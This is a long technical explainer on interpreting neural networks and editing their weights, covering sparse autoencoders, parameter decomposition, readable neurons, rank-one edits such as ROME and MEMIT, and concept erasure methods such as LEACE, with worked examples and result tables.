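The penalty keeps most entries of z at zero, so the autoencoder must reconstruct each input from a few columns of D, each of which is a direction. A layer of 1,000 units might yield 10,000 directions. A person or a language model then looks at the inputs that give each entry of z its highest values and proposes a name for that entry.

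This method needs no labels for training, but it may not find "red" as a single concept. It may find "red fruit" and "red cars" separately, and an editor would then have to change both. A plausible name for a result is also weak evidence that the network has learned the concept, because common quality scores can be high even for a network with random weights, so the causal test is still necessary. SALVE, a method for permanently changing a network's weights, starts from directions of this kind.

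### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition looks for separate mechanisms in the weights themselves. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) splits each weight matrix into a sum of rank-one parts:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part measures how far the activations lie along its v and adds that much of its u to the output. In the tomato example, one part could detect "red" and another "striped". A matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, so even overlapping concepts can each have their own part.

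Many different sums give the same matrix, so the method needs a way to choose among them. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, trained the parts so that as few as possible are necessary for any one input. Removing any combination of the others, wholly or partly, should leave the output nearly unchanged. During training, their method searches for the combinations whose removal changes the output most and adjusts the parts to reduce that change. Removing all the unnecessary parts together would be a weaker test, because two parts with opposite effects could cancel out and both look unnecessary.

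Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. The method provided 38,912 parts. About 10,000 of these were used at all, and an average of 205 were used at any position in a text. Many had recognisable roles. For example, two parts of one attention layer together detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is". As a proof of concept, they also used the parts to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions.

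The parts only approximate the original model. Keeping only the parts the method identified as necessary raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. When the search for damaging combinations ran for 160 steps instead of 20, the gap between the model's original and altered predictions grew about thirtyfold. Someone could therefore edit the right part and still miss some of the mechanism.

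*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes a method that jointly learns directions in the activations and parts of the weights. These parts were easier to interpret than those from the method of Bushnaq and colleagues.

### Are single neurons readable after all?

Autoencoders and parameter decomposition would be less necessary if single units were already readable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that most of them are. Cammarata studied neurons, meaning the hidden units in a network's feed-forward layers, and treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate half-neurons. In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of half-neurons had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable,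 using older tools and models.

Cammarata helped establish the superposition account but now rejects its best-known evidence, which came from the image classifier InceptionV1. In one example, a circuit seemed to spread information about cars into units for dogs, so that later units could recover it. Cammarata points out that no later unit uses that combination. In another, a neuron responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responded to a V shape common to both.

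The last layer of InceptionV1 originally had almost no easily readable neurons. When Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements but the same size and data, 99–100% of them were readable. In smaller versions, neurons responded to broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than to mixtures of unrelated ones. If the same holds for fruit, a grower with a small classifier might find a neuron for "red fruit" but none for "ripe tomato".

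The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations to include, as Cammarata acknowledges. Other measurements avoid some of that judgement:

- Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computations about as sparsely as the directions from sparse autoencoders do.
- Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a model that sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of neurons also let a language model predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, compared with random text. Random text is an easy comparison, though. Passages about green fruit would be a harder test for a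 "red fruit" neuron.
- Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of only at what makes them fire. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

The J-lens reads out the concepts a model represents in its inner layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates* that it averages slopes over many positions in a text.

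A neuron with a single, easily described kind of output can still be awkward to edit. Shone and Dunlap found one in the language model Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" in two unrelated facts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Changing the neuron's output would affect both facts. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, even though most of those neurons stand for related concepts.

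*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) is also mainly about the number of neurons involved. It measures how many neurons each of 23 models must keep to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 per token. The team also notes that Tigges and colleagues tested only one model and left out an expert that processes every token. Counting that expert raises the share kept from 7.8% to about 18%.

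Readable neurons may also have misleading connections. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains that even perfectly separated concepts must pass through a space with fewer dimensions than there are concepts. As a result, a large weight can connect two concepts that are never active together, and someone reading that weight would infer an influence that never occurs.

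Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between the two camps, expecting overlapping directions in the residual stream (the list of numbers that carries information from layer to layer) but not in the neurons. One reason is that Bushnaq and colleagues, including Linsefors, found fewer active parts than neurons in the feed-forward layers they decomposed, though only in one small model.

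Critics quoted in the press were less impressed. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the top models work.

An editor needs to understand only the parts of a model that handle one concept. The new results are encouraging because finding a neuron from its description requires no labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that neurons chosen this way steer a model about as well as trained methods. These neurons are usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering changes only activations, however, and a permanent edit may still have to alter many neurons.

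### Training weights that people can read

Researchers can train a network with very few connections instead of searching a densely connected one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with small transformers trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

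To find the circuit for a task, the researchers removed as many units as they could while keeping the error low. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks with the same overall loss. They also passed the causal test in both directions. Freezing everything outside a circuit at its average activation preserved performance on the task, while removing the circuit badly damaged performance.

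One circuit determines whether quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. Its first neuron responds to both kinds of opening mark, and its second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text. The circuit has nine connections, so an editor could probably reverse its behaviour by changing the sign of one of them.

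Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the text so far, much as the handwritten fruit program averages redness over a row. Gao and colleagues predicted from this design that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. The prediction was correct, and ordinary networks of similar ability made the same mistakes.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and a researcher took about a day to interpret each circuit. In more complex tasks, some concepts were still spread over several units that also had other functions.

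Gao and colleagues therefore also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with linear maps to translate activations between them. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon. Both tests changed activations, so they do not show which of the ordinary model's weights to edit. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, but that the same is not true of weights in ordinary models.

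## Rewriting one association in an inner layer

Suppose the grower has found the activations that represent a dimly lit red tomato in an inner layer, and wants the layer to give the same output for them as for a tomato in daylight. A short formula gives the change to the weights from two lists of numbers, the key k and the value v. The key is the activations that enter the layer, and the value is the output the layer should give for them.

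### A layer as a memory

The names come from an idea of the early 1970s, which treats a weight matrix as a memory. Such a memory stores pairs of keys and values in one sum:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …

If the keys have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, multiplying W by k₁ returns exactly v₁, because every other key has a dot product of zero with k₁. A layer with 512 inputs can have at most 512 such keys. If there are more, some must overlap, and even the best W only approximates the right values.

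In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) assumed that training a layer produces something close to a memory of key-value pairs, even though nobody deliberately stores them. They worked with generators, networks that turn random numbers into realistic pictures. In one layer of a generator, a key is the list of 512 activations at one place in the picture, and its value is a small patch of features that later layers use to draw the picture. The same key tends to match similar places in many pictures, so changing its value should affect all of them.

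### The change that disturbs least

The change to the weights, ΔW, has to supply the difference between the desired output and the current one:

ΔW k = v − Wk

Many matrices ΔW satisfy ΔWk = v − Wk. The best one changes the layer's outputs for ordinary inputs as little as possible. Let r be one row of ΔW and e the matching entry of v − Wk. For an ordinary input x, the row adds r · x to one output. The average of (r · x)² over many ordinary inputs is rᵀCr, where C is the average of xxᵀ. The best row therefore minimises rᵀCr while keeping r · k = e.

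At the minimum, the slope of rᵀCr must point along k. Otherwise a small step at right angles to k would lower the disturbance without affecting the edit. This gives Cr = μk for some number μ, so r = μC⁻¹k, where C⁻¹ is the inverse of C. Putting this into r · k = e gives μ = e / (kᵀC⁻¹k). Stacking the rows gives the whole change:

ΔW = (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

This is a rank-one edit. It adds a multiple of the column v − Wk to the output, and the row determines that multiple for each input. The row does not depend on v. Because C does not depend on the edit, an editor can compute it once and reuse it.

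Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, where W and C are both the identity matrix, so the layer passes its input on unchanged. The edit should make the key (1, 1) give (2, 1). The missing part is (1, 0), and kᵀC⁻¹k is 2, so the change is:

ΔW = [[0.5, 0.5], [0, 0]]

The third column of the table shows the results. The edit is exact, and the key (1, −1) keeps its output because it is at right angles to (1, 1). But (1, 0) now gives (1.5, 0). If the first input stands for "red" and the second for "round", an edit meant for things that are both red and round has also changed the output for things that are red but not round.

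| Key | Before | After, C = identity | After, first input usually stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (0.4, −1) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1.5, 0) | (1.2, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 1) | (0.8, 1) |

In the last column, the first input is typically twice as strong as the second, so C is [[4, 0], [0, 1]]. The formula then puts most of the change on the second input, and the side effect on (1, 0) shrinks from 0.5 to 0.2. The side effects on rarer keys grow, including on (1, −1), which the first edit had left unchanged.

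A person cannot specify a key of 512 activations by hand, so the methods below compute the key and value from something a person can supply.

| Network | The person supplies | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image generator | An object to copy, a place to paste it, and similar places | Activations at those places | Features that draw the object |
| Image classifier | A photograph and an altered copy | Activations for the altered part | The layer's output for the original part |
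| Text-to-image model | Two phrases | The encoding of a word in the first phrase | The layer's output for that word in the second |
| Language model | A statement with a new ending | Activations at the end of the subject's name | An output that makes the model give the new ending |

### Hats for horses

Bau and colleagues built an interface for people who do not train networks. To put hats on horses, a user selects a rider's helmet in one generated picture by painting over it, then pastes it onto a horse's head in another. The user then marks the heads of a few more horses to show where the change should apply. The software updates the weights in about eight seconds. The edited generator drew hats on horses of many shapes and sizes, although its training photographs contained no horses with hats.

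In a post announcing the work, David Bau (2020) compared earlier edits of single pictures to changing one record in a database, and this method to changing the program's logic.

Real layers contain steps such as ReLU, so the formula no longer gives the exact column. Bau and colleagues kept the row C⁻¹k and found the column by gradient descent. Fixing the row limits which inputs the edit can affect. In one test they replaced the domes of churches with pointed spires and checked 10,000 pictures. The edit, which used ten directions instead of one, changed 92% of the dome area as intended. Fine-tuning (further training) of all the weights on the same example changed 41%. On a measure of visible change outside the domes, the edit scored 0.02 and fine-tuning 0.36. Training a single layer without fixing the direction changed 81% of the dome area but scored 0.29 for changes elsewhere.

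The context the user marks also affects how well an edit works. A rank-one edit that turned domes into trees succeeded on 40% of the dome area when its direction came from one picture, and on 49% when it came from several.

Copying and pasting cannot express rules that involve two places in a picture. A generator of kitchen scenes, for example, had learned to draw reflections on tables when windows were bright. Bau and colleagues used 15 pairs of pictures, with and without windows, to find a rank-one change that reversed this rule, so that adding a window made the table darker.

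### Treating snow as road

In 2021, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, in *Editing a Classifier by Rewriting Its Prediction Rules*, applied the method to classifiers. They wanted an ImageNet classifier to recognise vehicles on snowy roads, which are rare in its training data. They made a single example as follows:

1. Take a photograph of a police van and mark the road in it.
2. Make a copy in which a snow texture covers the road.
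3. Use the activations for the snow, just before the chosen layer, as keys.
4. Use the layer's outputs for the original road as values, and compute a rank-one edit that connects the two.

The edited layer outputs roughly what it would have output for a bare road, so later layers can work as before. The edit doesn't use the label "police van", and nothing in it is specific to vans.

Santurkar and colleagues tested the edit on real photographs of other objects in snow, including school buses, fire engines and traffic lights. Accuracy rose consistently across several classes. Fine-tuning on the same altered photograph and its label did not improve accuracy, whether it changed one layer or that layer and all later ones.

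An edit like this could easily reduce accuracy on classes that depend on snow, such as skis. Of the 50,000 ImageNet test images, 246 contained snow, and accuracy on these fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, a net loss of three images. Santurkar and colleagues warn that the edit would be a poor choice if snow were essential for recognising some class, and only someone who knows the task can judge whether it is.

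A second edit dealt with a confounder in CLIP, which classified household objects as iPods if they had a piece of paper with the word "iPod" attached. One example that mapped the written word to a blank area corrected all the errors in a test with six photographs. Fine-tuning later layers as well could correct many of them, but it tended to cause new mistakes, such as connecting the word "iPod" with the class of the training example.

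For a larger test, the researchers used software to alter objects and backgrounds in existing datasets, for example by giving vehicles wooden wheels. Editing with three examples from one class often removed more than 20% of the errors that these alterations caused in other classes. Fine-tuning worked on the class that the examples came from but usually caused more errors than it corrected in the others.

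This is some of the most direct evidence that an edit can replace training examples, but it is weaker than "one example" suggests. In the larger test, Santurkar and colleagues chose the layer and other settings using labelled validation images, which they had generated automatically. A grower without a similar set would have to guess which layer to edit. They also compared the edit with fine-tuning on examples from only one class. A comparison with fine-tuning on snowy photographs of several classes would show how many photographs the edit can replace.

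A grower could try the same procedure with colour by darkening a tomato in one photograph and mapping the dim red to the daylight red. If the edit generalised as the snow edit did, it would also help with cherries and peppers in dim light.

### Making roses blue

Text-to-image models draw red roses unless the prompt names another colour. *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, 2023) introduced TIME, a method that changes such assumptions using two phrases, for example "a pack of roses" and "a pack of blue roses".

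TIME edits the layers in which the picture takes in information from the prompt. Before those layers, a text encoder turns each word into a list of numbers that also reflects the words around it. The encoding of "roses" in the second phrase therefore already contains some blue, and TIME can discard the word "blue" itself. If c is the encoding of "roses" in the first phrase and c* its encoding in the second, the new weights W′ minimise:

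|W′c − Wc*|² + λ|W′ − W|²

The full version adds up the first term over all the words in the first phrase. For a single word, the solution is:

W′ = W + (Wc* − Wc)cᵀ / (cᵀc + λ)

This is the rank-one edit with C set to the identity and a small λ in the denominator, which weakens the edit slightly. With λ = 0.1, the value TIME normally uses, the first output for the key (1, 1) in the small layer above would be 1.95 instead of 2. The edit takes about 0.4 seconds and changes matrices that hold 2.2% of the image model's weights.

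Orgad and colleagues tested 104 pairs of phrases. For example, after an edit from "a dog" to "a green dog", a puppy should be green too, but a cat should not. They used CLIP to judge the pictures.

| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Edited phrase shows the new property | 10.5% | 88.1% |
| Related phrases show the new property | 12.3% | 69.0% |
| Neighbouring phrases keep the old property | 90.1% | 68.3% |

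The edits usually worked, but they also wrongly changed more than a fifth of the pictures for neighbouring phrases. A larger λ reduces these side effects but makes the edits generalise less.

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, trace the problem to the second term of TIME's formula, which resists change equally in every direction. An edit that makes doctors female might therefore also affect teachers. In their method, the user instead lists concepts to preserve, such as "poppies" and "tulips" when editing roses. The new weights minimise:

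sum over edited concepts of |W′c − v|² + sum over preserved concepts of |W′c − Wc|²

This also has an exact solution, so it needs no training. In the small layer, suppose the user asks for (1, 1) to give (2, 1) and lists (1, 0) as a key to preserve. The new weights, [[1, 1], [0, 1]], meet both requests exactly. But (1, −1), which the original edit left unchanged, now gives (0, −1). Listing (1, 0) moves the side effect to an unlisted key, so choosing which keys to list requires knowledge of the field.

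### Changing a fact in a language model

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses the same formula to change facts a language model has learned, such as the city where the Space Needle is. The method is called rank-one model editing (ROME).

They used causal tracing to choose where to edit. They added noise to the subject's name until the model lost the right answer, then restored activations from the undisturbed run one place at a time. Restoring the middle layers at the last token of the name helped most, apart from places near the end of the model, and feed-forward layers contributed much more there than attention. However, the place can depend on how the fact is worded. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) traced three sentences that place the Eiffel Tower in Paris and found the strongest effect in a different layer for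 each (16, 12 and 20).

A feed-forward layer has two weight matrices, and ROME edits the second. The person supplies a statement such as "The Space Needle is in Paris", with its subject marked. ROME then does the following:

1. It runs the model on 50 short random texts that each end with "Space Needle", and averages the activations entering the second matrix. This is the key.
2. It uses gradient descent to find an output for the layer that makes the model answer "Paris", leaving the weights alone. A second term in the loss keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" about the same, so that the subject doesn't turn into something else. The result is the value.
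3. It inserts the pair with the rank-one formula, using a C estimated from Wikipedia text.

Only the last step is a direct calculation. The second step takes the place of the altered photograph used in the snow edit, because nobody has an example of the activations for a Space Needle in Paris.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, using 7,500 false statements. The last column of the table covers similar subjects, such as other buildings in the same city, whose answers should stay the same.

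| Method | New answer, edited prompt | New answer, paraphrases | Old answer, similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| The same, with small changes only | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME was the only method tested that both generalised well and had few side effects. The test was lenient, though, because an answer counted if it was more probable than one alternative, even if the model would have generated something else. ROME also edits an association in only one direction, so after an edit to "The Space Needle is in …", changing the answer to a question about Seattle's iconic landmark requires a separate edit.

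Benz and colleagues offer ROME and other editors in an interface that requires no programming. Their examples suggest that a model processes an inserted fact somewhat differently from a learned one. When GPT-2 XL continued "Elon Musk was born in", signs of "South Africa" first appeared in layer 39. After an edit changed the birthplace to "Germany", the new answer was already ranked first in layer 24.

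The interface also displays the formula's denominator, kᵀC⁻¹k, which can signal a bad edit. When an edit to place China in Antarctica used a prompt that began with "China", both the denominator and the size of the change were outside their normal ranges by a factor of about 1,000. The edit ruined the model, raising its perplexity fiftyfold.

### Many facts at once

MEMIT, a successor to ROME, inserts a batch of facts together. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, write its change as:

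ΔW = RKᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K are the new keys, and those of R are the differences v − Wk. The formula balances fitting the new facts against preserving the old ones, which C represents. In the small layer, the first output for (1, 1) would therefore be 1.67 instead of 2. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers.

New facts can also interfere with one another. Tian, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *AnyEdit++* that the possible interference grows with the similarity between keys. This matters when an editor inserts a long text piece by piece, because neighbouring pieces tend to have similar keys. Their method starts a new piece wherever the model assigns the next word a low probability, which makes the keys less alike than they would be if the text were cut at regular intervals.

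AlphaEdit, a later method, protects old keys more strictly. Before computing the change, it removes from each new key whatever lies along the stored ones. Sun and colleagues give its formula as:

ΔW = RKᵀP(KKᵀP + I)⁻¹

P is the matrix that does the removing, and I is the identity matrix. If (1, 0) is a stored key in the small layer, P turns (1, 1) into (0, 1), and the change is [[0, 0.5], [0, 0]]. The output for (1, 0) stays the same. The output for the edited key moves only halfway to its target, because the I in the formula penalises large changes. A layer that already stores as many independent keys as it has inputs has no free direction, so in practice such a method has to use directions in which ordinary inputs have only small components.

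### Deciding which inputs an edit reaches

In all these edits, an input that resembles the key receives part of the change. Li, Xu and Xu (2026), in *ALOE*, treat what to write and which inputs should receive it as separate problems. They give each edit i a gate gᵢ, and the output of the layer becomes:

Wh + u₁g₁ + u₂g₂ + …, where gᵢ = φ(αᵢ(aᵢ · h/|h| − τᵢ))

Here uᵢ is what the edit adds, and aᵢ is the direction that triggers it. The function φ rises smoothly towards 1 when h is aligned closely enough with aᵢ, and is exactly 0 when that alignment is well below the threshold τᵢ. The number αᵢ sets how sharply φ rises.

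In the small layer, a gate can change the output for the edited key without changing the outputs for the other three keys, which a rank-one edit cannot do. The gate's address points along (1, 1) and its threshold is 0.85. The edited key scores 1, which opens the gate. The keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) score 0.71 and (1, −1) scores 0, so a sharp enough gate stays closed for all three.

Training the addresses takes more examples than ROME needs. For an edit to someone's birthplace, ALOE uses a paraphrase of the request, an unrelated input, and other questions about the same person, such as who employs them. These other questions matter most for drawing the boundary because they share the person's name with the edit. ALOE also adds weights to the layer for every edit, while the earlier methods keep its size fixed.

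With up to 1,301 edits in each of three models, ALOE gave the new answer to 95.5–99.9% of the original requests and left 98.1–100% of unrelated behaviour unchanged. But it answered only 21.7–47.2% of rewordings correctly, and AlphaEdit often did better on these. The addresses were evidently too narrow, since in one model the gates opened to 0.86 on average for the original requests but only to 0.06 for rewordings.

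Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, instead make the key cover more contexts. Diffusion language models fill in missing words anywhere in a text, so the activations at a subject's name can also reflect words that come after it. The key for one fact therefore changes with the wording of the question. Their method makes many versions of a single statement with different words hidden, including some that show the new answer and hide the subject. It averages the keys in each direction and finds one value that works for all the versions.

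This raised the share of reversed questions answered correctly from 22.4% to 63.2% in one model and from 20.3% to 83.6% in another, while published editors for ordinary language models had gained less than three percentage points. Part of the difference comes from the models, because in an ordinary language model the activations at a name cannot depend on the words after it, so hiding those words would not change the key.

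## Removing a concept from a trained network

In a widely used public collection of skin photographs, colourful band-aids appear beside harmless moles but not beside cancers. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, warn that a network trained on these photographs can learn that a band-aid means "benign", and may then miss a melanoma beside a band-aid. Repairing the network means making it ignore band-aids without changing anything else it has learned.

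### Projecting a direction out

Let u be the concept's direction, scaled to length 1. Removing it from the activations h, as in the causal test, sets the concept's score u · h to zero. This amounts to multiplying h by a fixed matrix, called a projection:

h′ = (I − uuᵀ)h

An editor can build this projection into the weights W of the layer that produces h, or into the weights V of a layer that uses it:

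- Stop the layer from writing u: W′ = (I − uuᵀ)W, with the same change to its biases.
- Stop the next layer from reading u: V′ = V(I − uuᵀ).

If h passes directly from one layer to the other, the two edits have the same effect. But in transformers and many image classifiers, several layers add their outputs to a shared list of numbers that all later layers read. Editing what one layer adds to this list leaves any "band-aid" signal from other layers in place. Editing how one layer reads the list blocks the signal from every source, but only for that layer. Removing the concept everywhere means editing either what every layer adds to the list or how every layer reads it.

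A score of zero may also be unusual. If photographs without band-aids typically score 2, setting every score to 0 gives later layers activations they never met in training. Class artifact compensation (ClArC), from *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), instead sets the score to its average for photographs without the artefact. If z is the average of their activations, then:

h′ = h − u(u · (h − z))

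The extra term is constant, so an editor can add it to the next layer's biases, making the whole correction a permanent weight edit. Another version of ClArC gives every image the artefact's average score, then trains the later layers further so they learn to ignore the artefact.

To find u, for example as a difference of averages, the user needs a yes-or-no label for each photograph in a sample. All the photographs should come from the same class; otherwise u will also contain some of the difference between moles and cancers.

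### Damage to related concepts

Suppose a layer represents "red" along (1, 0) and "ripe" along (0.8, 0.6). Removing "red" turns "ripe" into (0, 0.6), which cuts its squared length by 64%, from 1 to 0.36. In general, the share lost is the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions. For random directions in 1,000 dimensions, the loss is typically only 0.1%, so removing a concept mainly damages related concepts.

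In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) measured this damage in skin-lesion classifiers after removing the concepts of three artefacts (band-aids, skin markers and light reflections). The direction for reflections also responded to pale skin and white patches, features that may matter for a diagnosis. They therefore tried applying the correction only when the network predicted a class linked to the artefact, or only when a detector found the artefact. The table gives the accuracy of one network, a ResNet-18, on photographs without these artefacts and on photographs with an added reflection.

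| Correction | No artefact | Added reflection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 50.1% |
| Always | 61.0% | 45.1% |
| Only for linked classes | 83.3% | 59.5% |
| Only when a detector finds the artefact | 83.0% | 46.2% |

Correcting every photograph made the network worse, even on photographs with a reflection. The class condition avoided this damage but left much of the network's reliance on the reflection. By one method of tracing a prediction back to pixels, the reflection's share of the evidence fell only from 23.9% to 19.1%. In a test with computer-generated birds and ten misleading background objects, removing all ten directions cut accuracy on clean images from 93.3% to 3.6%, while the class condition kept it at 93.3%.

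A conditional correction needs extra code while the network runs, because a fixed change to a weight matrix applies to every input. It can still improve accuracy considerably. Pahde and colleagues added a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's view, to 20% of the melanoma photographs in a training set. The resulting network classified 87% of clean test images correctly, but only 28% when every image had the circle. A conditional projection raised accuracy on the images with the circle to 60% and kept accuracy on clean images at 87%.

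Users can also improve the direction itself by pasting the artefact onto clean photographs and comparing each original with its edited copy. For reflections, Bareeva and colleagues found that a direction derived from such pairs had an average overlap of 0.62 with the actual change in activations, compared with 0.47 for one from existing photographs.

### Erasing a concept with the least change

*LEACE* (2023) describes an eraser that takes into account how activations vary together. For a yes-or-no concept, its formula amounts to:

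h′ = h − δ (δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

Here δ is the difference of averages, μ is the average of all activations, and Σ is their covariance, which measures how strongly each pair of units varies together. The row δᵀΣ⁻¹ has the same role as the row C⁻¹k in a rank-one edit. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that plain projection is the special case in which μ is zero and Σ is the identity.

In the fruit example, let redness r and ripeness p each be 1 or −1, equally often and independently of each other. The activations are r(1, 0) + p(0.8, 0.6), and the formula becomes:

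h′ = h − (1, 0)(h₁ − 1.33h₂)

This turns "red" into (0, 0) and leaves "ripe" at (0.8, 0.6), so removing "red" no longer damages "ripe". The second unit depends only on ripeness, so its activation indicates how much of the first unit's activation comes from ripeness, and the formula keeps that part.

Real tomatoes, however, are usually red when ripe. If redness and ripeness agree in three quarters of the fruit, LEACE leaves only (p − 0.5r)(0.8, 0.6).

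| Fruit | Share of all fruit | Ripeness before | Ripeness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and ripe | 37.5% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red and unripe | 12.5% | −1 | −1.5 |
| Green and ripe | 12.5% | 1 | 1.5 |
| Green and unripe | 37.5% | −1 | −0.5 |

Red and green fruit now both average 0. Because these averages are equal, a linear classifier trained to predict the concept with a standard loss can do no better than one that ignores the activations. This guarantee of LEACE is called linear guardedness. Among erasers of this form, LEACE also changes the activations least, on average.

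The information can remain despite the guarantee. A nonlinear classifier that can tell the four values in the last column apart recovers the colour every time. Even a simple cut-off at 0, which separates ripe from unripe fruit, predicts the colour correctly 75% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) warns more generally that nonlinear predictors may still recover the concept and that a linear score may still rank examples usefully. It also mentions SPLINCE, a variant that preserves the covariance between the activations and the label the network is meant to predict.

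LEACE needs concept labels to estimate δ, but not to estimate Σ and μ or to apply the finished eraser. The guarantee is exact only for the data used to fit the eraser, and it is weaker on other data if the fitting sample is small or unusual.

### Erasing concepts from image generators

In text-to-image models, a user can name the concept to remove instead of labelling photographs. The method of Gandikota and colleagues, which can make roses blue while preserving tulips, can also replace a concept with something neutral. Let the columns of E be the encodings of concepts to erase, those of V the outputs they should give instead, and those of P the encodings of concepts to preserve. The new weights are:

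W′ = (VEᵀ + WPPᵀ)(EEᵀ + PPᵀ)⁻¹

The preserved concepts can still change. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) compares the calculation to fitting a line through scattered points: the best line need not pass through any of them. For example, take a layer that passes its two inputs on unchanged, and ask it to send "red" (1, 0) to zero while preserving "ripe" (0.8, 0.6) and "round" (0, 1). The formula gives:

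W′ = [[0.32, 0.24], [0, 1]]

"Red" becomes (0.32, 0), "ripe" becomes (0.4, 0.6) and "round" becomes (0.24, 1). None of the three meets its target, because two dimensions are too few to meet three independent targets at once. Real layers have many more dimensions, but overlapping concepts cause the same kind of compromise.

Later methods are designed to reduce this damage. Upman et al. (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, use the concepts they want to keep to compute which direction to remove, and give less weight to components that those concepts depend on. Their method changes activations, not weights. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) describes another method, MACE, which can erase up to 100 concepts but requires training a small add-on for each one.

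A generator that no longer draws a concept on request may still be able to draw it. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) reports recovering erased concepts from edited models, including ones edited with the formula above. Such edits seem to break the connection between a word and a picture without removing the information needed to draw the picture. That may be enough to stop roses from being red by default, but it is weak protection if the concept must never appear.

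### Turning down a discovered feature

Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, starts without concept labels. A sparse autoencoder finds directions in the activations just before the classifier head, and a person looks at images and heat maps to decide what each direction represents. If cⱼ is the direction's entry for unit j, SALVE changes each weight w that the head gives to that unit:

w′ = w · max(0, 1 − α|cⱼ|)

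The number α controls the strength of the edit, and changing the minus sign to a plus strengthens the feature. The edit is permanent and needs no further training of the classifier.

SALVE's formula shrinks every weight from the units involved, even if those units also carry other concepts, so it is not a projection. In the earlier example of a tomato score, the weights (0.2, 1.1) gave "red" an influence of 1 and "striped" an influence of −0.5. With α = 1, the formula reduces the weights to (0.08, 0.22). This reduces the influence of "red" to 0.22, but also shrinks that of "striped" to −0.07. Projecting out "red" would give (−0.4, 0.3), which removes the influence of "red" completely and keeps that of "striped" at −0.5.

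The side effects were small in Flovik's main test, on a ten-class image classifier where most classes had one dominant feature of their own. Suppressing the church feature reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero and left other classes relatively unaffected. But a rank-one edit based on a single photograph did about as well, and so did steering.

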